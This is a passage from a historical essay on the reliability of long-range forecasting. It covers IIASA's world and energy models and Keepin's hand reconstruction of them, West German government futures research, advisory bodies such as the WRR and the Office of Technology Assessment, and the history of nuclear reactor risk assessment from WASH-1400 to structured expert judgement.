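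Nordhaus also complained that modellers called their assumptions "conservative" without saying how unlikely a worse outcome was. He proposed using ordinary statistics to work this out. Suppose a model turns an uncertain input a into a result x, and f(a) is the probability density of a. If each x comes from only one a, the density of x is f(a) × |da/dx|. For example, an economy that grows by between 1 and 3 per cent a year will be between 1.6 and 4.4 times its present size after fifty years, and the formula can be used to calculate how likely each size is. A modeller who picks 1.6 can then say exactly how cautious that is. But the big world models had hundreds or thousands of uncertain inputs, and running this test on the computers of the time would have been prohibitively expensive. Nordhaus concluded that such models were "simply too big to evaluate".

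### What the modellers conceded

Before the sixth conference, IIASA asked some twenty scholars what they wanted to know from the seven teams that had finished a world model. The scholars sent more than 200 questions, which the institute condensed into a questionnaire on topics including purposes, methods, testing and clients. Several teams had already broken up. Some of the modellers who replied rewrote the questions, and others sent their general philosophy of modelling, so the answers were hard to compare.

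The editors nevertheless drew up twelve statements about the world that they believed all the modellers would accept. One was that no known physical or technical obstacle prevented the world from meeting everyone's basic needs. Others were that population and physical capital cannot grow forever on a finite planet, that present policies would widen the gap between rich and poor, and that none of the purely technical remedies tested in the models was enough.

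This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though it impressed the editors because some teams had built their models to refute others. No computer model is needed to see that growth on a finite planet must end. The statement about technical remedies depends on which remedies the teams chose to try, and World3's builders had mostly tried one-time improvements. The modellers also agreed only on general statements, while their numerical forecasts differed. Like members of a Delphi panel, modellers who share a profession and a set of worries can agree without having learned anything from their models.

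Their advice on how to build models has aged better, partly because it came from people describing their own failings. They agreed on the following points, among others:

- Nobody should expect precise predictions from a computer model of society.
- Social and political forces matter most for the future, and the models represented them worst.
- Modellers should test their work far more thoroughly, against the real world and for sensitivity to uncertain inputs.
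- They should spend a substantial part of their resources on documentation, complete enough for another team to reproduce every published result.
- They should involve any identifiable client directly and often.

The modellers did not agree on how to test a model, how large it should be, or how far ahead they could forecast with it. The title of *Groping in the Dark* comes from a fable about a man who lost his key at home but looks for it under a lamp because the light is better there. Bruckmann and his co-editors thought that world modellers were at least searching in the right place, even though it was dark. That may be so, but results are also harder to check there.

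### *Energy in a Finite World*

IIASA did eventually build a world model of its own, for energy. The project's leader was Wolf Hafele, a physicist who had earlier run West Germany's programme to develop fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. More than 140 scientists worked on it over seven years, and it required at least 225 person-years and $6.5 million. The team published the results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. The book centred on two scenarios up to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low, for each of seven world regions.

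The team described a loop of three computer models:

1. MEDEE-2 calculated the demand for energy from assumptions about population, economic growth and ways of life, such as how far people travel and how warm they keep their homes.
2. MESSAGE found the cheapest way to meet that demand, within limits on how fast companies could extract each fuel and build each kind of power station.
3. IMPACT calculated the investment, labour and materials this would take, and the team used the results to correct the economic growth assumed at the start.

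The team was supposed to repeat the loop until the numbers were consistent. In *Need for Nuclear Power Worldwide*, a paper for American readers, Hafele called this a "highly iterative model set" and offered the scenarios as the factual basis of the energy situation. One of the conclusions he called robust was that nuclear power would supply about 23 per cent of the world's energy in 2030, whether growth was high or low.

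Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work with these models, but what he found troubled him, and he began to investigate it instead. Keepin (1983) calculated in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* that the nuclear forecast would require a new 1,000-megawatt plant every four to six days for fifty years. He also found that the modellers had never closed the loop. They admitted in their technical volume that the link from IMPACT back to MEDEE-2 existed only "in theory".

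### Rebuilding the results by hand

Keepin then tried to reproduce the scenarios with a hand calculator. For oil in the region that combined Western Europe with Japan, Australia and a few other countries, he assumed that producers would pump the cheapest oil as fast as the modellers' limits allowed, then move on to the next cheapest when it ran out. He set imports at the highest level the modellers permitted. He expected a rough resemblance to the published scenario, but his results matched it almost exactly. For coal, the modellers had entered a ceiling on the region's production that rose from 550 gigawatt-years in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015, and the program returned the same figures as its forecast.

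For electricity, Keepin ranked the power sources by the assumed cost of supplying one kilowatt for a year: $85 for hydroelectric power, $136 for ordinary nuclear reactors, $143 for breeder reactors and about $153 for coal. Starting with the cheapest, he used each source up to its limit until he met demand. In the high-growth scenario, his result was identical to the program's up to 2010. After that, the program phased out coal a little more slowly because it included a penalty for leaving power stations idle.

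Most of the limits came from one equation:

yₜ = γyₜ₋₁ + g

Here yₜ is the most capacity the world region can add in period t, and the modeller chooses γ, g and the starting date. With γ at 1.5 and g at 2 gigawatts, for example, the successive limits are 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25 gigawatts. Once breeders were the cheapest source still available, the program added as much breeder capacity as this limit allowed. The rise of the breeder in the published graphs therefore followed the limit that the modellers had set by choosing these three values.

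The breeder's cost advantage was also fragile. In the model, breeders at first cost $7 more than ordinary reactors. When the region's cheap uranium ran out in 2005, the cost of an ordinary reactor jumped from $136 to $146, which made the breeder 2 per cent cheaper. The program then added breeders at the maximum rate. The modellers had assigned only 1.6 per cent of Latin America's uranium to the cheap category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7 per cent in that category, the low-growth scenario would contain no breeders before 2030.

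The team had published a sensitivity test, but it doubled the cost of all electricity sources together. That left their ranking by cost unchanged, so the test could not reveal the problem. Two IIASA papers from 1974 had already revealed sensitivity problems in an early version of MESSAGE. A 1975 report on an extended version found that a technology's share of supply could range from zero to over 70 per cent as costs varied. The final study did not cite these findings.

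Keepin published his results in *Policy Sciences* as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984). In a companion article, Brian Wynne examined how the institutional setting had shaped the study. Together they argued that IIASA had presented the opinions of a few people as the result of a neutral calculation.

### IIASA's reply

Hafele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep a mass of assumptions consistent, not to forecast. The limits used in the models came from other parts of the study, they wrote, and coal experts had worked painstakingly to set them. They argued that rebuilding the answer was easy once somebody else had found the right inputs, since "there is nothing easier than a solved problem." They conceded that the cheapest-first method was "flip-flop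 in nature", because a tiny cost advantage could reverse the result.

Their best point concerned Keepin's most dramatic example. He had raised the cost of nuclear power in the low-growth scenario for the United States and Canada by 16 per cent and the limit on coal by what he called 7 per cent, and nuclear power had disappeared from the scenario by 2030. But the 7 per cent was the increase in the total over fifty years. In 2030, his figure for coal was almost 40 per cent above the original limit. Hafele and Rogner ran the real program with a 7 per cent increase throughout.

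| Share of electricity in 2030 | Original scenario | Keepin | Hafele and Rogner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8% | 85% | about 60% |
| Nuclear | 77% | 0% | about 25% |

IIASA was right that Keepin had described his change misleadingly. But even in IIASA's rerun, nuclear output fell by two-thirds and coal output rose sevenfold. Nobody in 1981 could know nuclear costs fifty years ahead to within 16 per cent, so the rerun is good evidence that the forecast for this region was not robust.

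The defence of the limits is more reasonable, because a ceiling on coal production can reflect real knowledge about mines and harbours. If so, the evidence for the scenario is what the coal experts knew, and readers needed to see it. The team had published few details and called some of its numbers "guesstimates". Hafele and Rogner also argued that breeders would be necessary in the long run because uranium would become scarce. That argument may be sound, but the computer models add no evidence for it.

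Schrattenholzer (1984), a member of the team, was more candid in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set*, writing that the scenarios were very much the result of expert judgement. Many people in the late 1970s doubted that the world could meet its energy demand. The team had raised the supply limits and lowered the demand projections until they just overlapped, which left "very little room for optimization". He recommended building the smallest model that answers the question and involving decision makers throughout. His own team had no decision makers to work with, since no one governs the world's energy. He thought this was perhaps lucky, because the team could not make mistakes in dealing with them.

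### Accuracy and what a model adds

Schrattenholzer later checked the forecasts in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992). The low-growth scenario had come close to the world's total energy use up to 1990, but its nuclear forecast for 2020 was at least three times the median of newer projections. He also noted that most critics had offered no scenarios of their own. One group that had offered them projected less energy use for 2020 than the world had already reached in 1990.

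The low-growth scenario's projection of total energy use has stayed close to the actual figure. For 2020 it was equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of oil, and the world used roughly 14 billion. This was partly luck, because the former Soviet bloc used less than half the energy projected for it, while developing countries used far more than projected. Nuclear power supplied only about 5 per cent of the world's energy.

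A forecast can thus be fairly accurate even if its model adds almost nothing. Hafele's team may simply have had good judgement about total demand. An outsider can test what a model contributes by trying to reproduce its main result from the inputs with the simplest possible arithmetic. If this works, the result deserves as much trust as the inputs, however large the program is. A short calculation is easier to check than a long one, so this simplicity is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when forecasters cite the size of the program as a reason to believe them.

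The outsider should also change an uncertain input by a plausible amount and see whether the conclusion survives. The best input to change is one that could reverse the result, such as the cost of one technology relative to another. A stable result can be misleading if tight limits leave the program no alternative. Hafele and Rogner pointed out that coal was already at its ceiling in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, so no change in costs could have made the program switch to it. The outsider therefore has to vary the limits too. Critics later ran much the same checks on the timeline model behind *AI 2027*.

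A model's result may vary widely with an input because the future really does depend on that input. An honest forecaster would then give a wide range and explain what would lead to the high or low end, but Hafele reported a single figure of 23 per cent.

All this requires access to the inputs. IIASA had released a 570-page volume of them, which an earlier critic of the models could not consult in 1981. Keepin also had the energy group's final computer printouts and worked at the same institute.

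## Futures research in the Bonn chancellery and the reasons for the wider decline

Hafele's energy modellers had no decision makers to work with, which one of them thought might be lucky. The Centre Berlin for Futures Research, which opened in 1968, worked for the West German chancellor's office in Bonn and the government of West Berlin in the early 1970s, but lost both clients within a few years. Seefried's *Zukünfte* (2015) draws partly on government files that record what officials said to one another about futurists. The officials who dealt with the Centre complained a good deal, though their main complaint was about something other than wrong forecasts.

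### A government that wanted to plan

In the 1950s most West German politicians were wary of planning because it reminded people of the command economy in East Germany. The long boom made them more willing to plan. A recession in 1966 and 1967 ended quickly, and all the parties came to believe that the economics minister, Karl Schiller, had ended it by managing demand. According to Seefried, later research has not confirmed this, but the belief greatly improved the reputation of planning. By early 1969 the Social Democrats were declaring that science now made it possible to look ahead.

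The chancellery seemed to need modernising. *Der Spiegel* had reported that its photocopier did not work and that the intercom in the chancellor's anteroom was dead. When Willy Brandt became chancellor in 1969, the new head of his office, Horst Ehmke, turned a small planning staff into a department under a young professor, Reimut Jochimsen. From early 1970, every ministry sent the department a monthly data sheet on its politically important projects for the next six months. The department entered these in a computer and gave all the ministries the results. At first the system did little more than show ministries each other's upcoming projects, but Jochimsen wanted to build a rolling four-year programme on it and eventually to plan 12 to 15 years ahead.

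The Centre's chief executive, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He offered the government computer models of research policy, budgets, traffic, population and even world government. Seefried (2017) observes in *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945* that the Centre no longer cared much what it modelled, because it thought its method would work on any topic. Koelle gave a talk to the officials preparing a reform of the federal administration. Their chairman, Adolf Theis, was convinced afterwards that nobody else in West Germany could offer such expertise, and the Centre then received its commissions.

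### BESI and PLABUND

The Berlin Simulation Model, or BESI, was a planning tool for large cities. Koelle and seven other researchers designed it for the West Berlin government, and the federal reform group took part. It was supposed to work like this:

1. The researchers would divide the condition of the city into sectors and components and choose measurable indicators for each.
2. The politicians would set a target, a date and a warning threshold for each indicator. The researchers thought they could get some of these goals by breaking the mayor's policy statement down into variables.
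3. Once the researchers had entered the data, the program would give a warning when an indicator was about to cross its threshold. It would also simulate what would happen if the government took a particular decision.

The warnings and the simulations required different kinds of knowledge. A program needs only current housing statistics to warn that too few flats are empty. Calculating how a rent freeze would change the number of empty flats five years later requires a tested theory of how landlords, builders and tenants behave, and nobody had one for a whole city. Koelle thought that fully capturing the state of a city was mainly a matter of effort.

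Politicians often leave policy statements like the mayor's vague on purpose, because their supporters disagree about what to sacrifice when there isn't enough money for both housing and roads. Turning such a statement into numerical targets exposes the disagreement, but the researchers treated the conversion as a technical step.

The second project was PLABUND, short for "planning aid in the federal administration", for which the Centre received two million marks. Its core was EIPE, an "experimental integrating planning and decision-making system" under the sociologist Helmut Klages. EIPE was meant to find out how ministries prepared their decisions and then to design an information system that connected them, not to serve as a forecasting model. Two political scientists, a sociologist and an economist were to spend three months working as assistant officials in four ministries, observing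 and interviewing their colleagues. They would then sort what the officials knew and assumed into a filing system.

The officials who had to supply the Centre with information had good reason to withhold it. Besides watching people at work, which is a reasonable way to learn about an organisation, the Centre wanted to measure how much freedom the lower levels of a ministry had, so that ministers could bring them into line with government policy.

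### Why the contracts ended

Officials in the chancellery soon objected that the researchers had no administrative experience, and some worried about losing their freedom to act. The Centre replied that the bureaucracy was shutting itself off from outside knowledge. Both complaints were probably partly true.

The Centre's language made things worse, because most of the officials were lawyers and the Centre wrote in the vocabulary of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Even Theis, who had been so enthusiastic, complained that he could not understand the texts. His group turned to a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which it considered more pragmatic. The officials were therefore willing to listen to outsiders, as long as they could see how to use the advice.

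The Centre had also promised too much. As Seefried points out, it claimed to be competent in every field of policy, and then had to compete with specialists in each. A transport ministry that already employs traffic engineers has little use for a general systems analyst unless the analyst can tell it something the engineers can't.

Meanwhile the planning department was losing its own disputes within the government. Other ministries feared for their influence, and cabinet members joked that the department was a toy steam engine. In the summer of 1971 it became clear that the budget would not cover all the reforms the Brandt government had planned. Ehmke had to move to another ministry in 1972, and Helmut Schmidt, as finance minister, blocked a direct link between the budget and the department's plans.

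The federal reform group stopped funding BESI in 1972 and the West Berlin government followed in 1974, when the model was still only a pilot. The oil crisis began in October 1973, so it cannot explain the first withdrawal. Seefried finds that confidence in technology and prediction was already declining around 1970. The oil crisis ended what remained of the planning department's ambitions, because the department's procedures could not settle disputes over a shrinking budget.

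In 1975 the Centre's new deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, wrote a much more modest programme. Futures researchers should explore possible developments, judge them against different goals, and ask how far public decisions could influence these developments. They should combine several methods and care more about improving people's lives than about displaying impressive technique. The programme was sensible and close to what de Jouvenel had recommended for years, but it didn't bring the money back. Ossip Flechtheim, who sat on the Centre's board of trustees, asked the research ministry whether the Centre might become a national clearing house for new strategies and plans. An official noted on his letter that the ministry already had too many of those. The ministry advised Mackensen to apply for a project on the service industries, a subject the Centre hardly worked on.

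### What Bonn bought instead

The government was still interested in the future. At the end of 1974 the research ministry set up a discussion group on analysis and forecasting that included economists, political scientists, industrialists, trade unionists and Wolf Hafele. In 1975 it paid Eduard Pestel, whose world model had competed with World3, to build a version for West Germany. Pestel was well connected, and one of his sons worked at the ministry.

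Pestel's team combined the model with several scenarios. In the reference scenario, unemployment rose from about one million to nearly four million in the early 1980s, then fell below one million during the 1980s and 1990s as the population shrank. Newspapers covered this widely. Schmidt, who was chancellor by then, asked for a summary in 1979, but Seefried could not establish whether it led to any decision. The ministry found the model useful for stimulating thought but said it left out too many economic relationships to support recommendations. This judgment was fair. Unemployment reached about 2.3 million in the mid-1980s and never fell below one million again, so the team was right that unemployment would become a problem but overestimated the peak and badly underestimated how long it would last.

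An official who reviewed the discussion group in 1976 found its meetings fruitful, but thought a good newspaper would have covered much of what was said. He recommended inviting fewer experts in general systems analysis and more specialists in particular subjects. When the cabinet later wanted a study of technology and jobs, the ministry approached twelve institutes, but not the Centre's successor. It gave competing contracts to two of them, the Ifo economic research institute and the consultancy Prognos. Seefried takes this as a sign that officials were losing faith in scientific forecasts. Competing contracts are also a good way to buy forecasts, because if two independent answers differ, the client knows not to rely on either.

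The study of nuclear war by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's group contrasts with BESI. The group divided West Germany into zones and calculated deaths, injuries and damage to housing and industry under various scenarios. It found no scenario in which the country could use military means to stop an opponent from carrying out its threats. The question was narrow, and the answer was easy to understand and suited Brandt, who wanted better relations with the East. The project's design also made any other conclusion unlikely. The government in Bonn would listen to futurists, but it helped if they reached a conclusion it already liked.

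### A Dutch council and an American office

Three other official bodies also date from 1972. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) compares two of them, the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) and the Swedish Secretariat for Futures Studies. Keizer was on the WRR's staff, but the account of the WRR is not particularly flattering.

The WRR began as a plan that Ehmke might have liked. In 1970 a group of social scientists and senior civil servants proposed a planning council above the separate ministries. A committee worked out the details, mostly in private. When the proposal reached the government in 1971, protesters from the churches and the New Left, who called themselves Working Group 2000, denounced it as a pact between officials and experts over the future. The government decided that the plan went too far and created a scientific council instead of a planning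 body.

The protesters also wanted the council to serve parliament, and they didn't get that. But the law that parliament passed in 1976 contained several safeguards:

- The council would provide "information" for government policy, not "advice" to the government.
- The government had to respond to each report within three months, so it could not quietly shelve one.
- Members served for five years, longer than the four years between elections.
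- The council chose its own subjects, after consulting ministers and other interested parties.

The WRR has lasted for more than fifty years, and its view of its own craft is close to Mackensen's. WRR's *Government and Future Research* (1988) recommended that official studies of the future pay more attention to uncertainty and alternative developments, instead of mostly continuing existing trends. WRR's *Uit zicht* (2010) discusses what makes futures work good and what its pitfalls are. The council has been less careful about the distinction its founding law makes. The entry *Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid* from INGSA, an international network for science advice to governments, describes the council's task as giving "science-based strategic policy advice".

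The Swedish founders took democracy more seriously. They circulated their plans to trade unions and civic groups and held public hearings, and part of their report was turned into a cartoon. But the secretariat belonged to the prime minister's office, and despite this public participation, the Liberal Party objected that a Social Democratic government had set up an agency to promote socialist futures. A new government moved the secretariat under an agency for the research councils in 1979, and in 1985 it became an independent research institute with little direct influence on policy.

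The American case is more discouraging, because Congress had taken care to protect its Office of Technology Assessment from that suspicion. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Outside experts reviewed the drafts, and the reports usually set out several options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 studies, and other countries copied the idea. But in the 1980s its sceptical reports on missile defence annoyed supporters of President Reagan's programme, and other critics complained that its studies took too long to be useful in debates on legislation. The Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut government spending, starting with Congress itself. Although some Republicans fought to keep the office, Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but did not repeal the law that created it.

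The WRR's guaranteed reply and long terms probably helped it survive, but the two countries' political systems also differ. Dutch governments are coalitions, and some of the parties in one cabinet often return in the next, whereas an American election can give control of the whole of Congress to people with no obligation to an agency. There are too few cases to tell how much the safeguards contributed. The American office shows that careful, balanced work is not enough to ensure an advisory body's survival.

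### Explanations of the wider decline

Historians and participants have offered several explanations for the wider decline of futurology. The Bonn files best support the explanation that futurists promoted a general science of planning to officials who wanted help with particular problems, and had little else to offer when planning lost favor. The futurists could have promised less from the start, which is a lesson for any field that advises governments.

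**Failed forecasts.** Economic institutes and Prognos had predicted steady growth, and the recession that followed the oil crisis made their figures worthless. The research ministry responded by requesting fewer exact forecasts and more work on structural change. Jochimsen, once a great enthusiast for planning, remarked in the late 1970s that experience with longer-term forecasts was not exactly encouraging. But the ministry kept hiring economic forecasters, including Prognos. A government needs a growth estimate for every budget, and economists can correct their errors in the next year's forecast.

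Futurists mostly predicted things that nobody could check for decades, so their best-known failures came too late to have caused the decline of the 1970s. Those failures did help keep the field's reputation low afterwards. *Back to the future again* (1989), Management Today's review of Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes*, was still making fun of Herman Kahn's hundred innovations. Forecasters can learn from the economists and include some predictions that fall due within a year or two.

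**Attacks on the methods.** Sackman's critique of Delphi and the Sussex group's *Models of Doom* appeared after the first cut in Bonn, so they can't have caused it. They also didn't deter the research ministry, which hired Pestel two years after *Models of Doom*. Prognos even included a Delphi survey in its plans for the study of technology and jobs. The attacks probably did more harm among economists and statisticians, whose approval futurists needed to be accepted as scientists. They are also the most useful part of this history for other forecasters, because the critics identified faults that a field can correct, such as vague questions and untested inputs.

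**The end of planning.** Rescher connects the boom with what *A Fallen Branch from the Tree of Knowledge* calls the "Advice Establishment", the academics, technical experts and pundits who served on government boards and commissions. The big futures studies of the period shared the basic aim of guiding public policy. If he is right, the field was bound to suffer when governments wanted less of such guidance. West Germany fits this explanation well, because planning became less important in politics there and, from the mid-1970s, a growing number of Free Democrats in the governing coalition wanted the state to steer the economy less.

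But some demand remained, since the research ministry set up its discussion group and commissioned Pestel after the oil crisis. The end of planning explains why nobody wanted another BESI, but not why the remaining work went to other people. Futurists could not have prevented the change in politics, but they could have depended less on one political project.

**Political division** is central to Andersson's account. Flechtheim began one of his books with two encyclopedia entries for "futurology". The West German entry described it as the systematic and critical analysis of future issues, and the East German one as an attempt by "bourgeois scientists" to predict the development of capitalism. Western futurists were also divided among themselves, and the radicals spoke of "establishment futurology". Funding sources added to the distrust. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anticommunist network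 whose seminars helped to start Western forecasting, turned out in 1967 to have links with the CIA. According to Andersson's interviews, members of the World Futures Studies Federation did not know about de Jouvenel's connections with the American establishment, although his association housed their headquarters.

The federation was supposed to bring the factions together, but the RAND group never joined. UNESCO twice refused it a higher status, saying it did not represent the world. In 1980 it had 152 members from Europe, 71 from North America, and 30 each from Africa and Asia. No organisation could therefore speak for the whole field or say which work fell below its standards. This must have hurt the field's scientific standing, but it is harder to show that it drove clients away. Economists also disagree about politics and still advise governments. In the Netherlands, the protests may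 have led to a better institution. Jungk and Galtung mostly wanted to reach the public, so it would be odd to count their lack of influence on ministries as a failure. Secrecy about funding is the part of this story that other fields can act on.

**Popular futurism.** Journalists and celebrities could make claims about the future without review by specialists. Alvin Toffler, who made the futurists famous, annoyed many of them with his sensational style. In 1966 Time reported that the designer Buckminster Fuller expected politics to fade away in a world of plenty. More serious work also reached the public before specialists could check it. *The Limits to Growth*, for example, came out two years before its full equations. Such publicity may well have encouraged scientists to dismiss the field, but there is little direct evidence that it did. In West Germany, media excitement first helped futurists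 win political attention, and it was the Centre's prose that annoyed Theis. Still, the modellers would have lost little by publishing the technical report first.

**Absorption into other fields.** Some futures research survived under other names. A Fraunhofer institute for systems technology and innovation research, founded in 1972, worked with Mesarovic on his model and still exists. The Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT) in Berlin dates from 1981 (Kreibich 2011, *IZT Berlin*). IZT's *Our fields of research* includes projects on climate-friendly school kitchens and the use of raw materials in global supply chains. These projects are much closer to the specialised work that the ministry official asked for in 1976 than to Koelle's model of an entire city.

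Insiders such as Kristóf, who regards futures studies as a mature discipline, would reject the word "decline". In *The Story of Futures Studies*, Kristóf and Nováky (2023) write that people stopped saying "futurology" because futurists had come to prefer exploring several alternative futures to making predictions based on probability, which they considered of limited use. Kristóf and Nováky based their history on 23 publications they found by searching for reviews and histories of futures studies, and such a search will mostly turn up work by people who stayed in the field. The two concede that futures studies never became part of political science, mainly because policy is usually concerned with the short term.

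## Reactor accident probabilities and structured expert judgement

Nuclear engineers faced a harder version of the futurists' problem, because officials wanted them to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. Their first major estimate lost official support in January 1979. Their method regained that support within a few years, and American regulators still use it.

In March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission was recruiting Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chances and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen proposed to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, according to the historian Wellock in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some officials already hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, according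 to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975. Rasmussen's study, usually known as WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years.

### Fault trees and event trees

American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting. This shows only that meltdowns probably happen less than once in about 70 reactor-years. But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count, so Rasmussen's team broke the accident down into smaller failures like these.

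A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to its causes. In an example from NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. Losing either is enough to disable them, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. Both have to fail, so here the analyst multiplies. With invented figures for the grid and the diesels, the calculation looks like this:

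- The grid fails when needed: 0.02
- The diesels fail when needed: 0.05
- Alternating current fails: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001
- Direct current fails: 0.001
- The safety systems lose power: 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

An event tree runs the other way, from a first fault to its possible outcomes, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. If a large pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the chance of then losing power is 0.002, the probability of both is 0.0001 × 0.002, or two in ten million per reactor-year. Four safety systems, including the power supply, give 16 branches, but the analyst can strike out about half of them because the other systems can't work without electricity. Adding the probabilities of the branches that end in a melted core gives the total probability of a meltdown from that first fault.

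The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If there is also a probability of 0.001 that one flood disables both the grid and the diesels, the probability of losing alternating current doubles. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Rasmussen's team spent a lot of its effort looking for such cases.

The team took most of its failure rates from other industries, such as chemical plants and coal or oil power stations. Specialists then raised the rates for parts that would work in radiation or very hot steam. *Expert opinion* (Bedford and Cooke, 2012) describes the study's data as based on unstructured surveys of experts. Many of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, so a computer repeatedly drew random values for the rates and combined them to estimate the uncertainty of the result.

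The team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that this estimate was right to within a factor of five. The executive summary added that a hundred reactors were no more likely to kill a thousand people than a meteor striking an American population centre.

### What the Lewis group found

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had understated its uncertainty.

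Their worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the reaction. The figures imply that a single rod fails once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in 10¹² attempts. If one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it, they fail together once in a million. Rasmussen's team had no evidence for any particular figure in between, so it multiplied the two and took the square root:

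√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind" and that analysts who know so little should publish only the bounds.

They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, based on a real failure. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the whole shutdown system had not worked. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 0.00006. This was four to five times Rasmussen's figure.

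Lewis and his colleagues did not object to expert opinion as such. They pointed out that betting odds at a racetrack are also opinions, and match race results remarkably well over time. The experts on Rasmussen's team had estimated the probabilities of single steps towards a core melt, many of which resembled things they had seen, rather than guessing the probability of the melt directly. Delphi panellists, by contrast, usually guessed the date of the final event. Lewis and his colleagues worried more about steps that nobody had experience of, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting.

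The reviewers also called the study inscrutable. Outsiders could hardly follow one calculation from beginning to end, which made proper review nearly impossible. The summary, the only part most politicians read, was "a poor description of the contents". The reviewers also criticised the study's critics, who sent in assertions without evidence of error, and NRC staff, who had developed a "siege mentality" and could no longer tell good objections from bad ones.

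The power companies' research institute, EPRI, agreed with Lewis's group on most points but differed on accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down and on whether Rasmussen's numbers were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the numbers were probably too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. By contrast, the physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established.

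On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the review (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the review to all known recipients of the study, find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study, and keep using the method to compare designs and accident sequences. These comparisons were more reliable than the overall estimate because an error that affects two designs equally cancels out.

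### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

The meltdown at Three Mile Island improved the reputation of Rasmussen's team, even though they had called meltdowns rare. Regulators had worried most about a sudden break in the largest pipes, but the team had found that ordinary disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and the accident combined all three. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. Little radioactivity escaped, which also fitted the study's finding that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody.

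If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, the headline estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one melt. At the top of the stated range, one in 4,000, the chance is 12 per cent. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it suggests that the rate was nearer the upper end of the range, or above it.

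Both major investigations of the accident recommended that the NRC make more use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the method was now called, and one also recommended numerical safety goals. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every licensed plant to examine it for weaknesses, and nearly all chose to do so with a risk assessment.

### The second attempt

The NRC's replacement for WASH-1400, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The first draft, in 1987, drew 55 sets of comments totaling about 800 pages. The NRC changed so much in response that it later told people to stop using the first draft. It published a second draft in 1989, which a new committee spent about a year reviewing. The committee's chairman, Herbert Kouts, had been one of Lewis's reviewers. The final version, NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, came out in December 1990.

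The NUREG-1150 team treated expert judgement much more carefully this time. They chose experts with differing views, trained them to recognise common biases, and recorded their reasoning. Panels gave probability distributions for particular quantities, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, and the NRC published the members' names and employers. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* presents this process as a response to earlier criticism and says it made a comprehensive uncertainty analysis possible.

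The NRC reported disagreements between specialists instead of forcing a compromise. Two groups had estimated how often strong earthquakes strike the eastern United States, and the report gives separate results for each. In one worked example that uses the higher estimates, earthquakes damage the core several times as often as all the failures that begin inside the plant combined. Lewis's group had not accepted the earlier conclusion by Rasmussen's team that the risk from earthquakes was negligible.

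The NRC also warned readers not to treat the results as the risk of all American plants, or to use them as the sole basis for a decision. It listed factors the analysts could not measure well, including sabotage, ageing and management's commitment to safety. But the panels' answers had equal influence, regardless of how well the experts judged probabilities.

### Scoring the experts

Sackman complained in 1974 that nobody checked Delphi against anything outside the procedure. The mathematician Roger Cooke, at Delft University of Technology, made such a check part of the procedure. In his method, experts also answer "seed" questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well on these questions get more weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains the method and reports on 45 panels.

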